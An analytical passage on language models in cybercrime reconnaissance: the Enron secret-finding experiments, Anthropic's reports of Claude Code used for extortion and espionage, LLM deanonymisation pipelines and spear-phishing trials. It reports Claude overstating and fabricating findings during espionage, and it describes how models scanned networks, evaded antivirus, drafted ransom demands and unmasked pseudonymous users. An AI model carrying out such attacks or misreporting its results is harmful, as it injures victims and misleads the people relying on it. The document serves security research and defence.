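The attacker pays the last cost once, however many victims there are. Suppose, for illustration, that it is $50,000 and each victim brings in $1. With 100,000 victims he clears $50,000, but with 1,000 he loses $49,000. Anything he spends on an individual victim comes out of that $1, so he can't pay someone to read each person's files for a day.

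Criminals therefore prefer methods that work the same way on everyone. The standard one is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone with a good backup can ignore the demand. Many gangs now also threaten to publish the files they copied, but they select them crudely, often gigabytes at a time that may or may not be sensitive. Carlini and colleagues think there is very likely something most people would pay more for than getting their files back.

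A language model could change either side of the formula. It could make weaknesses cheaper to find, even in obscure programs that nobody has bothered to attack. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet check 200 little-used browser extensions. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and they confirmed 19 by hand. Tests of hacking ability can cover this kind of technical reconnaissance. A model could also raise the profit per victim by reading each person's files and picking out the threat that would hurt most.

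### Finding passwords

The researchers began with secrets that have a recognisable form, such as passwords, credit card numbers and Social Security numbers. Companies use software to find these in their own files and stop them leaking, and the researchers used Google's version as a baseline. Google's software found just over 300 passwords in the Enron emails, with a precision just under 70%. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%.

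Processing all the emails also cost far more with a model, about $60 to $100 for the most economical ones, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. By the paper's figures, the model is worth the extra money if a password sells for more than 40 cents, or a credit card number for more than $4.48. This assumes that a person can remove the false matches at no cost, which favors the older tool because about three in ten of its matches were wrong. But people email passwords much less often now than they did at Enron, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact counts.

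The gap was wider on text that the older software handled poorly. The researchers translated a sample of 1,000 documents into other languages. The conventional tool did about as well in French and German as in English, but in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found just 21 passwords. The model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages, so a thief with a model no longer needs to know the language his victims write in. In another test, a model read 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination, some of them handwritten, and found 708 genuine Social Security numbers along with 59 false ones. Conventional text recognition followed by a search found 142.

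### One affair among 150 people

Passwords tend to look alike, so they are easier to search for than an affair, which emails can reveal in almost any words. To look for secrets like affairs, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's whole correspondence and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. In one man's emails, the model identified a woman as apparently his wife because the two discussed groceries and errands. It concluded that he was having an affair with a female colleague because they flirted and met in secret. The researchers judged this correct.

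The model connected small details much as Ruth Tarrow's profiler did, although here the details were all in one mailbox with the owner's name on it. The request was also ordinary, so a developer who screens for talk of blackmail would have had little to detect. Lermen and colleagues raised the same difficulty about their own method.

This one striking success doesn't establish how reliable the method is. The researchers give no error rate for the search. They could hardly have measured what share of Enron employees' secrets it found, since nobody has a complete list. The emails have also been online for so long that the model may have seen them, or gossip about them, in training. It would not have that advantage with freshly stolen files.

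It was also expensive. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find the affair reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. The cost of each usable secret matters more to a blackmailer than the cost of each person searched. If the total were $3,000, that would be only $20 per employee, but the search turned up one affair, so the blackmailer would have to get $3,000 from one man just to cover the cost of the search.

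Results with other kinds of files were uneven. One researcher supplied 540 photos taken on his phone in 2024. The models used them to work out his relatives' identities, birth dates and addresses, where he had travelled, and some medical information from a scanned invoice. Another model went through 680 recorded Enron phone calls, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one example, the speakers appear to be inventing a reason to shut down equipment.

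A search of a million random images from the web went much worse. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 of them were, a precision of under 6%. Many of the others were stock photos or mock credit cards. The spy hunt had the same problem with false alarms. At about a cent per image, the search would cost $10,000, or more than $800 for each real document. Bank statements should be more common on a stolen phone than among random web images, so precision would probably be better there.

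### What a false accusation costs

Carlini and colleagues think errors matter little to criminals. If one attempt in ten fails because the model hallucinated, the attacker earns a tenth less. That is reasonable for passwords, since trying a wrong one takes almost no effort.

It is less convincing for blackmail. A man accused of an affair he isn't having is unlikely to pay, and he now knows that a stranger has been in his email. The paper describes a similar risk when an infected computer sends scam messages to its owner's contacts, because any recipient who isn't fooled may warn the owner. Suppose that one employee in 150 is having an affair and that the model wrongly suspects 2% of the rest (an invented rate). The blackmailer would have about three false accusations for every true one. He could pay someone to check them before writing to anybody, but that would bring back the cost of human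 labour.

### Prices since the experiment

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to make money, but that this wouldn't last. They were paying $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By late September 2026, about 16 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna could do the same for $0.10, a thirtieth of the price. The $0.10 figure comes from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and matches OpenAI's price list.

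Because a cheap model is useful only if it can do the job, researchers also track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that this cost falls five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the drop at thirteenfold a year. In their most dramatic example, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a hard science exam in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

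At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a given ability would become 9 to 22 times cheaper over 16 months. At Roodman and Bye's rate, it would become about 30 times cheaper. The drop in list prices is therefore at the fast end of these estimates. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline in the cost of a given score slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score to less than fivefold a year two years later.

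A thirtyfold drop would bring a $3,000 search of the Enron emails down to $100, or 67 cents per employee. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A science exam also doesn't measure how well a model infers what someone's emails leave unsaid, so a cheap model might still miss the affair.

The price of analysis matters so much because it can determine whether extortion is profitable. Suppose each victim has a 1% chance of paying $2,000 to keep a secret, so that an attempt brings in $20 on average. If the analysis costs $200, the attacker loses $180 per victim. If it costs $2, he gains $18 per victim, or $1.8 million from 100,000 victims.

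That calculation is favorable to the attacker because it attributes the whole $20 to the analysis. If an ordinary ransom demand would have earned $12 from the same victim, the analysis adds only $8, or $6 after its cost. If he also has to pay someone $10 per victim to check the findings, he loses $4. Once reading is nearly free, the remaining costs are mostly for people's time to check the results, handle the victims and collect the money, and those costs aren't falling thirteenfold every year.

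### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Three months after the Enron paper, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who was using a model to read stolen files for leverage, in an operation Anthropic calls GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on a computer, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it, but did not encrypt anything.

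According to Anthropic, the operation targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare bodies, emergency services, government offices and religious institutions. It isn't clear how many lost data. The announcement says "targeted" (Anthropic, 2025), while the full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" all 17.

Much of the model's work was breaking into networks. It scanned thousands of gateways that staff use to connect to their employers' networks from home, looking for vulnerable ones. During live intrusions it helped collect login details and move between machines, and it disguised malicious programs so antivirus software would miss them. A developer testing its models for hacking ability would look for these skills.

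Once inside, the model extracted and organised thousands of personal, financial and medical records. It analysed the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The notes included exact financial figures and employee numbers, and the threats drew on the regulations that applied to each victim's industry. The model also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared ways of making money from the same theft. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or target individuals whose records were in it. In Anthropic's simulated example of such a plan, those individuals are an organisation's biggest donors.

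This is what Carlini and colleagues had predicted, except that the victims were organisations. A 1% chance of collecting $75,000 from an organisation is worth $750, so an extortionist could afford to pay a bookkeeper to look through its accounts for an afternoon. The attacks would therefore have been worthwhile even if a model hadn't made reading cheap. The model's main contribution was probably to let one person do work that would otherwise have taken a team, as Anthropic argues. The tailored demands may not have worked any better than a round number would have, and Anthropic doesn't report that anybody paid.

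The same document describes a case that comes closer to profiling ordinary people in bulk. Malicious programs known as infostealers copy saved passwords and browsing records from infected computers, and criminals trade the resulting files. A member of a Russian-language hacking forum showed other members a setup that connected Claude to such files. The system sorted the websites each victim visited into categories such as social media and games, ranked them by how often the victim visited them, and built a profile of the victim's behaviour.

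Anthropic thinks that profiles like these help criminals decide whom to attack first. They might, but the evidence is a demonstration on a forum, and Anthropic mentions no attack that used one. Counting visits to a website doesn't take a language model, though a model would help to recognise what an unfamiliar site is for and to turn a long list of addresses into a readable description. Even then, knowing that someone spends every evening on a chess site gives a fraudster a topic for an email rather than a secret to exploit.

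### The espionage campaign of autumn 2025

Carlini and colleagues had left governments out, reasoning that governments already have all the resources they need and would gain little from the models of the time. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, which the company labels GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

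Human operators chose the targets. The group had built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic estimated that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

Most of the stages Anthropic describes again involve breaking in. Claude mapped networks, found and tested weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and worked out which stolen logins opened which systems. An operator typically spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of this work before approving an attack.

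Claude then read the data the group had gained access to. At one technology company, it searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by its value as intelligence. In Anthropic's example of such a job, the model worked for two to six hours and wrote a summary, then a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing it and approving what to take. Far more text went into the model than came out, which is part of why Anthropic infers that Claude was analysing stolen material.

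The bottleneck in the OPM case was the labour of sifting stolen files. In the 2025 campaigns, the sifting took place during the operation, before the operators had decided what to keep. An intelligence service that works this way doesn't have to wait months to learn whether the files it stole are useful, and it can go back for more while it still has access.

The material was mostly technical, though. Anthropic describes Claude looking for trade secrets, system settings and login details, but not building profiles of employees. The closest it came was identifying the accounts with the most privileges, which can reveal who has access to what but not who is in debt or unhappy at work. Some of the operations Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) did involve surveilling people.

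### How far to trust these accounts

According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated what it had found while spying and occasionally made things up, so the operators had to check everything. For example, it claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

Errors in reading stolen data are more likely to go unnoticed than errors in breaking in. Anyone who tries a false login finds out immediately that it doesn't work, but a reviewer has to know the subject to notice that a supposedly secret document is worthless. A hacker with 20 minutes to approve the stolen files may not know it. Anthropic reports no errors in reading the data from the extortion campaign, but it would be surprising if there were none.

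Outsiders have had little evidence for checking these claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that the espionage report included none of the technical traces that would help others recognise the attack, and that the techniques were all standard and already detectable. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse everyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Other researchers suspected that the claims were marketing.

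Anthropic has an interest in its models looking powerful, although few companies would choose to publicize that Chinese spies had used their product. The day after publishing its summary, it also publicly corrected a claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model for an operation, since the company was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. If so, the campaign would be a poor guide to how states normally use AI, because a state that wanted secrecy would run a model on its own computers, where no developer could see the activity and report it.

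Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really sped up and which ones standard tools could have done as well. The Enron experiment measured this difference, known as uplift, for passwords, where a model found about twice as many as the existing software. For the campaigns, the only figure is a rough estimate from Klein, who told CyberScoop that the espionage operation would have taken about ten people without AI. He also said that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, which humans had done. His estimate covers the whole operation, so most of those ten people might have been needed to break in rather than to read the files.

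## Identifying pseudonymous users at scale: the 2026 deanonymisation study

Identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account can start from public posts, whereas the campaigns of 2025 began with a break-in. It therefore shows more clearly what a model by itself adds to reconnaissance. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues measured how often language models succeed at identifying pseudonymous users and what it costs.

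### From film ratings to ordinary prose

The earlier attack on Netflix's data used the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber could easily find that person's record. They matched some records to IMDb users, which revealed those users' apparent political preferences.

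The method scores how much two records overlap and gives more weight to films with few ratings, since thousands of people have rated any blockbuster. In the version that Lermen and colleagues adapted for comparison, a film's weight is 1/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is its number of ratings. A film with 20 ratings counts about two and a half times as much as one with 2,000. The method still works when dates are wrong or ratings are slightly off, but the data must be in a table.

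The 2026 study replaces the table with four steps:

1. Extract. A model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a city, a job or a hobby.
2. Search. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason. A model compares the closest 15 or 100 candidates with the target and picks the likeliest. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
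4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in each match and gives no answer below a chosen level.

People rarely state everything that a profile needs, so the first step relies partly on inference. Robin Staab and colleagues had already shown that models can infer details such as location, occupation and income from what people write online. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) tested a similar skill on study participants' public social media accounts. The system scored 97.3% for extracting facts, on a measure that combines precision with completeness, and 4.73 out of 5 for the attributes it inferred. Inference is less reliable when an account offers few clues. Casoria and Romano cite a study in which models' guesses about the demographics of X users were systematically biased for such accounts.

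### An agent with a search engine

The researchers first tried a simpler method than the four steps, giving an AI agent with web search a summary of someone's posts and asking it to name the author. The targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their pages on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The researchers removed names, usernames and personal links beforehand.

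The agent correctly named 226 of the identifiable targets, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and almost always gave no answer in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

It did worse on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics, with a precision of 72%, and 9 of 36 people who had posted on a career forum for software engineers. Many people in the second group discussed general programming topics, and their posts contained little to search for once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers.

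All these people had revealed their identities somewhere. The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published after redacting identifying details. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine correct after checking by hand, but they could not confirm the matches against the scientists' true identities. Tianshi Li, who had tried to identify people in the same interviews in an earlier study, had found six.

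Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also found six of the scientists. They then chose 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, picking ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Their agent made ten identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Because they had picked promising histories, ten out of 40 is weak evidence about AOL users in general. The agent also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked.

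### Matching against tens of thousands of accounts

An agent that searches the web is hard to study because it is unclear how much of the work the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran their four steps on fixed sets of accounts. In one test, they looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. In another, they split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two halves with a one-year gap between them, then tried to match each earlier half to the right later half among 10,000 candidates. The table shows recall when they made the system strict enough that 99% of its matches were correct.

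| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News | Earlier to later Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 4.4% | 16.0% |
| Extract, search and reason | 45.1% | 20.3% |
| All four steps, with matches ranked against each other | (confidence score already included above) | 38.4% |

On Reddit, the search step alone put the right account first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. Deciding which matches to believe was harder, because a target's best similarity score was barely better than chance at indicating whether the target had a match at all. The researchers therefore had a small model compare proposed matches in pairs and rank them all, which nearly doubled recall. This method needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit someone unmasking a whole forum but not a stalker with one victim.

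The study's most striking result, the rise from 0.1% to 45.1%, needs some qualification. The text of the paper also gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test. In addition, the older method was a weak baseline because it was designed for ratings, and the study applied it to 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages.

The gap between language models and the older method is much smaller on structured data. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users. When the attacker knew only two of a person's films, with some ratings and dates slightly wrong, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% or 60% for the original method, depending on its settings, and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight films, all three were right at least 97% of the time. Most of the gain in the newer study therefore probably comes from using text that the older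 method couldn't process.

People who write more are also easier to identify. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 9,781 people's comments in Reddit's main film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the people who had discussed a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

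### Who the test subjects were

Researchers can check a match only if they already know who the person is, which usually means the person wasn't hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to LinkedIn are probably easier to identify than most. Their clean-up removed anything that led straight to the owner but kept employers, home cities and the names of colleagues. The split Reddit accounts have a different weakness. Both halves come from the same account, whereas someone with a secret second account may talk about different things there. The study can't show whether the results would hold for people who were actively trying to stay anonymous, a question raised by a reader of the summary that Lermen and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong.

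Later work suggests that the success rate depends heavily on whom the agent is trying to identify. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, most of them with ordinary workers, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed repeated checks. They also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so that the correct identities were known. On those, the best models named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. The strict checks explain some of the difference, but people who invite questions from strangers have also usually left more to find than office workers have.

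In reply, Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, because a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary person. Results in *AgentDoxx* partly support this. Counting only the names that models gave with high confidence, Wen and Li found an average recall of 51% for professors and 6% for actors. Their precision figures imply a similar rate of wrong names in both groups, about six per 100 interviews. But because correct names were much rarer for actors, only 48% of the confident answers about them were right, compared with 90% for professors.

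### When most accounts have no match

The same problem arises, more severely, when the person isn't in the database at all. In most of the study's tests every target had a match somewhere among the candidates, but a real attacker usually doesn't know that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of targets that have a match. Of those targets, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *W* to the wrong person. *F* is the false alarm rate, the share of targets without a match for whom the system names someone.

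Suppose that *T* is 50%, *W* is 5% and *F* is 1% (all invented figures), and that an attacker tries 10,000 accounts. If every account has a match, the system gets 5,000 right and 500 wrong, so its precision is 91%. If only one in a hundred has a match, the same system gets 50 right and 5 wrong and raises 99 false alarms among the other 9,900 accounts, so its precision is 32%.

Narrowing the list first would help, as in the spy hunt. If one account in 20 had a match, precision would rise to 68%.

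Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that pass people's prompts to an AI company without revealing who sent them. They tried to link those prompts to customers the company already knew, and their test included outsiders, who were not among those customers. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of outsiders, they identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known users of coding tools, a group of about 30. For known users of a general chatbot, the figure was at most about 10%. If half of the chatbot users were outsiders, false matches would be at least as common as correct ones.

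Lermen and colleagues report a much more alarming result for rare matches. They estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, their system could identify at least 9% of the targets that do, at 90% precision. By their own formula, this requires a false alarm rate of about one in a million, but they had only 5,000 unmatched accounts to test on. A single false alarm among those would have reduced precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at the confidence threshold they chose. Zero in 5,000 suggests a low false alarm rate, but the true rate could still be about six in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of the matches the system reported would be correct.

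The figures for a million candidates are also estimates. With LinkedIn profiles, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% among 1,000 Hacker News accounts to 55% among 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to their results that falls about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in candidates and reaches 45% at a million. A similar line for the split Reddit accounts, based on three pool sizes, reaches 35%. They call the Reddit projection coarse and advise readers to allow large margins of error. Both lines assume that everyone has a match. An attacker who searches a whole platform would probably face both a huge pool and rare matches, but the study tests these difficulties separately.

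### Cheaper than an investigator, or better?

The 2026 deanonymisation study may be right that models mainly do a skilled investigator's work at a lower cost, but it didn't test any investigators on the same profiles, so nobody knows how many a person would have solved or how long it would have taken. If an investigator charged $50 an hour and needed three hours per profile (invented figures), investigating the 338 Hacker News users would cost about $50,000. The agent did it for at most $1,352. That would be a large uplift in scale and, for a novice, in depth as well.

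Some evidence suggests that models also have an advantage besides price. Wen and Li tested four models with web search turned off, and three still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the artificial interviews. They had evidently learned enough about these people in training to recognise them. Even with search turned on, one of the three, Kimi K3, often identified the person before it had seen any results. An investigator might recognise a few public figures from memory but could hardly remember hundreds of journalists, film-makers and professors. The advantage should be much smaller for people with little public presence.

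Writing style may also help identify pseudonymous users. Lermen and colleagues made little use of it, relying instead on the content of what people wrote. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that also measures features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. In principle, such an agent could identify someone who is careful never to mention a job or a city but writes the same way everywhere.

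The study is stronger evidence that reconnaissance is a danger of its own than the murders or the extortion campaign. The attacker doesn't need to hack into anything, so a test of hacking ability wouldn't measure the skill. The models were also far better at identifying users than earlier software. However, the experiments end once the system has identified someone, so they don't show how often people would be harmed.

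### Removing the clues

The usual way to protect a text before publishing it is to mask names, places and organisations. Ruth's masked text would still describe a control-systems engineer who has just adopted a greyhound and runs on Tuesdays. Wen and Li masked 143 of their artificial interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, and at least one model could still solve 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success from 75% to 34%. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. False details could also lead an attacker to harm an unrelated person.

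Language models can also help remove the clues. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a method that uses a model with web search to find details that could identify a person. It masks those details, writes several sets of vaguer replacements, and chooses among them mainly by how little they reveal. Li, Wen and Li tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an agent had previously identified the speaker or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. After ordinary masking, three attacking models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them. An earlier rewriting method by Staab and colleagues reduced that to 10 to 12, and the best versions of AURA reduced it to between zero and seven.

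This protection removes some useful content. By the researchers' measure, those versions of AURA kept 72% to 76% of the information that made the interviews useful, while masking kept 96%. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee stopped every identification at its strictest setting, but left no useful information. AURA has no such guarantee, and Li and colleagues warn that a stronger model may find clues that the current ones missed. Rewriting seems to help less with chatbot prompts, where Pham and colleagues found that it made a negligible difference to how many users they could identify.

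AI developers could instead tell their models not to identify people. In the *AgentDoxx* tests, this reduced average success to 22%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra named nobody when it had the most time to reason, while Llama 4 Maverick still named someone in 139 of 143 interviews. When models withheld a name, they had already found the right one in their search results 37% of the time, and they still described the person in detail 58% of the time. Two of the five most successful set-ups used open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without this instruction.

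Privacy instructions can also interfere with legitimate work. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables of invented records with one person in common. During an ordinary analysis, when nobody had asked for an identification, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7% and zero and made the analysis only slightly worse. But when the user named a person to find, for instance to investigate fake reviews, the same instruction lowered Claude 4.5's task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45.

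Lermen and colleagues think the most effective short-term step is for platforms to restrict access to users' posts by limiting how fast anyone can download them, detecting automated collection and blocking bulk exports. This would make it harder to search a whole site, but it would not affect copies that already exist. The researchers' own tests on split accounts used Reddit comment archives that anyone can download.

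## Does a better profile make an attack work? The spear-phishing experiments

The deanonymisation experiments ended once a system had identified an account's owner. An attacker gains from a profile only if it makes the attack more likely to succeed, and the best experimental evidence on that comes from spear phishing. Phishing means sending deceptive messages, usually to get people to open a link or give up a password. In spear phishing, the attacker writes the message for one person. Ruth Tarrow would probably delete an email about an unpaid parcel fee, but she might open one that appeared to come from the greyhound charity and offered help with Pilot's vet bill. Researchers can send people harmless versions of both kinds and count the clicks.

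### The 2024 experiment

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work. They expected "targeted marketing emails" and were told about the phishing only afterwards.

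An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o used those details to search the web for each person. It usually read two to five sources, such as a personal website or a social media account, before writing a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% were about the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. The participants had made this easier by saying where they worked and what they worked on. An attacker who started with only a common name would probably get more profiles wrong.

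The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

- 12% clicked the link in an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down to get it past spam filters.
- 54% clicked in an email by human experts.
- 54% clicked in emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the profiles.
- 56% clicked when a person could also correct the model's work.

The experts' email did as well as the emails based on individual profiles, even though the experts hadn't used any profiles. They sent their whole group the same invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which would appeal to almost anyone at a university. The jump from 12% to 54% may therefore mostly show that a plausible email beats spam. But with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the higher rates is almost 20 percentage points either way, so the profiles could have helped a fair amount without the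 experiment detecting it. Among participants who gave reasons, about 40% in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

The saving in labour is clearer. The researchers took 34 minutes per person when they did the same job by hand for four people, while the tool did it for about four cents. Most models refused when openly asked for a phishing email, but none refused to research the targets.

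In an earlier experiment by Heiding and other colleagues, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set method. The tie in the later study suggests that models had improved, although the participants and emails were different. The journal version of that study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), covers the same 101 people, so it doesn't add a second result.

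A click doesn't show that someone would have typed in a password or sent money. Heiding and colleagues had no data on that step, so they borrowed a figure from legitimate marketing, where typically 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. At that rate, 100 emails with a 54% click rate would produce one or two paying victims. Click rates can also understate the danger, because some participants may never have opened the email. Only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week.

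### The same model with and without web search

In *When LLMs Go Online* (2025), Kim, Song and colleagues tested agents on collecting personal data, impersonating people and writing phishing emails. For the first task, they gave the agents only the names of ten leading universities and asked for the contact details of their computer science professors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 612 professors, with correct email addresses for 94.6% of them and phone numbers for 62.4%. Google's Gemini refused the task. The abstract reports a precision of up to 95.9%, but in the results that number is the share of the professors found by GPT-4o for whom it also got the email address. The researchers counted a contact detail as found if any of five attempts was right, but an attacker wouldn't know which attempt was right.

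The agents then wrote social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Language models judged whether the posts were authentic, and they agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time. Among posts recommending research into AI, the judges accepted 93.9% of those GPT-4o wrote with web access and 75.5% of those it wrote without it. The researchers had no genuine posts for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether a professor's colleagues would be fooled.

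In the phishing test, the models wrote seven emails to each of 60 people, starting from only the person's email address. The recipients read the emails and answered a survey about what they would do. Web search raised the share who said they would click from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o (six more people) and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude (three more). The abstract's claim that agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67% is misleading, because 46.67% is the share who said they would click on one kind of email.

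This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the profile, since the same model wrote both versions. But search can also help a model come up with a better story, for instance by finding a real conference to mention. Search also helps only if there is information about the target to find. Among participants who worked outside universities, it made no difference to the click rate for Claude's emails, and for some kinds of email, up to 40.7% of these participants said that nothing in the text matched their own details.

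### A field trial with 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real clicks. The researchers ran it at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Staff knew that fake phishing emails would arrive in the following weeks.

The researchers' system searched the web for each email address and read the first five results. Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, then wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of fictional people and wrote the email. This cost about three cents per person. The system could personalize emails only for the 4,010 employees whose addresses led to public information. The others received one of two generic emails.

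The paper concludes that tailoring "almost triples" the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives the increase as threefold in one place and 2.4-fold in another. Both figures compare people who have a public presence with a group made up mostly of people who don't. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails. (The paper's own figure for the models' tailored emails, 10.0%, is a share of emails sent.)

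| Email | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 24.2% | 24.2% |

In the fairer comparison, tailoring multiplied clicks by about 1.5 or 2.1, depending on the generic email. Even these ratios are uncertain, because the generic emails received only 18 and 14 clicks. They also don't isolate the effect of the profile, because the emails' subject and sender changed along with the personal details. The generic emails were about a survey and a password, while the tailored ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations.

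The researcher's emails are more revealing because the writer changed while the information stayed roughly the same. A senior member of the team spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to them, using the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the models. The click rate was more than double that of the models' emails. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 26.6% of recipients clicked on emails that people had written using an organisation's internal information, compared with 16.7% for a model's emails. In both trials, how well the writer used the facts made a big difference.

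### One good fact or a long profile

In the Braunschweig trial, the models' tailored emails had the lowest click rate among people with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of these emails into three groups by profile length. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest.

They suggest that the models paraphrased more and drifted away from the person's interests when given more material. This may be part of the reason, but the measured differences were small. For example, the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. People with long profiles may also be more senior and used to invitations from strangers. The result resembles Slovic's finding that handicappers predicted races no better with 40 variables than with five.

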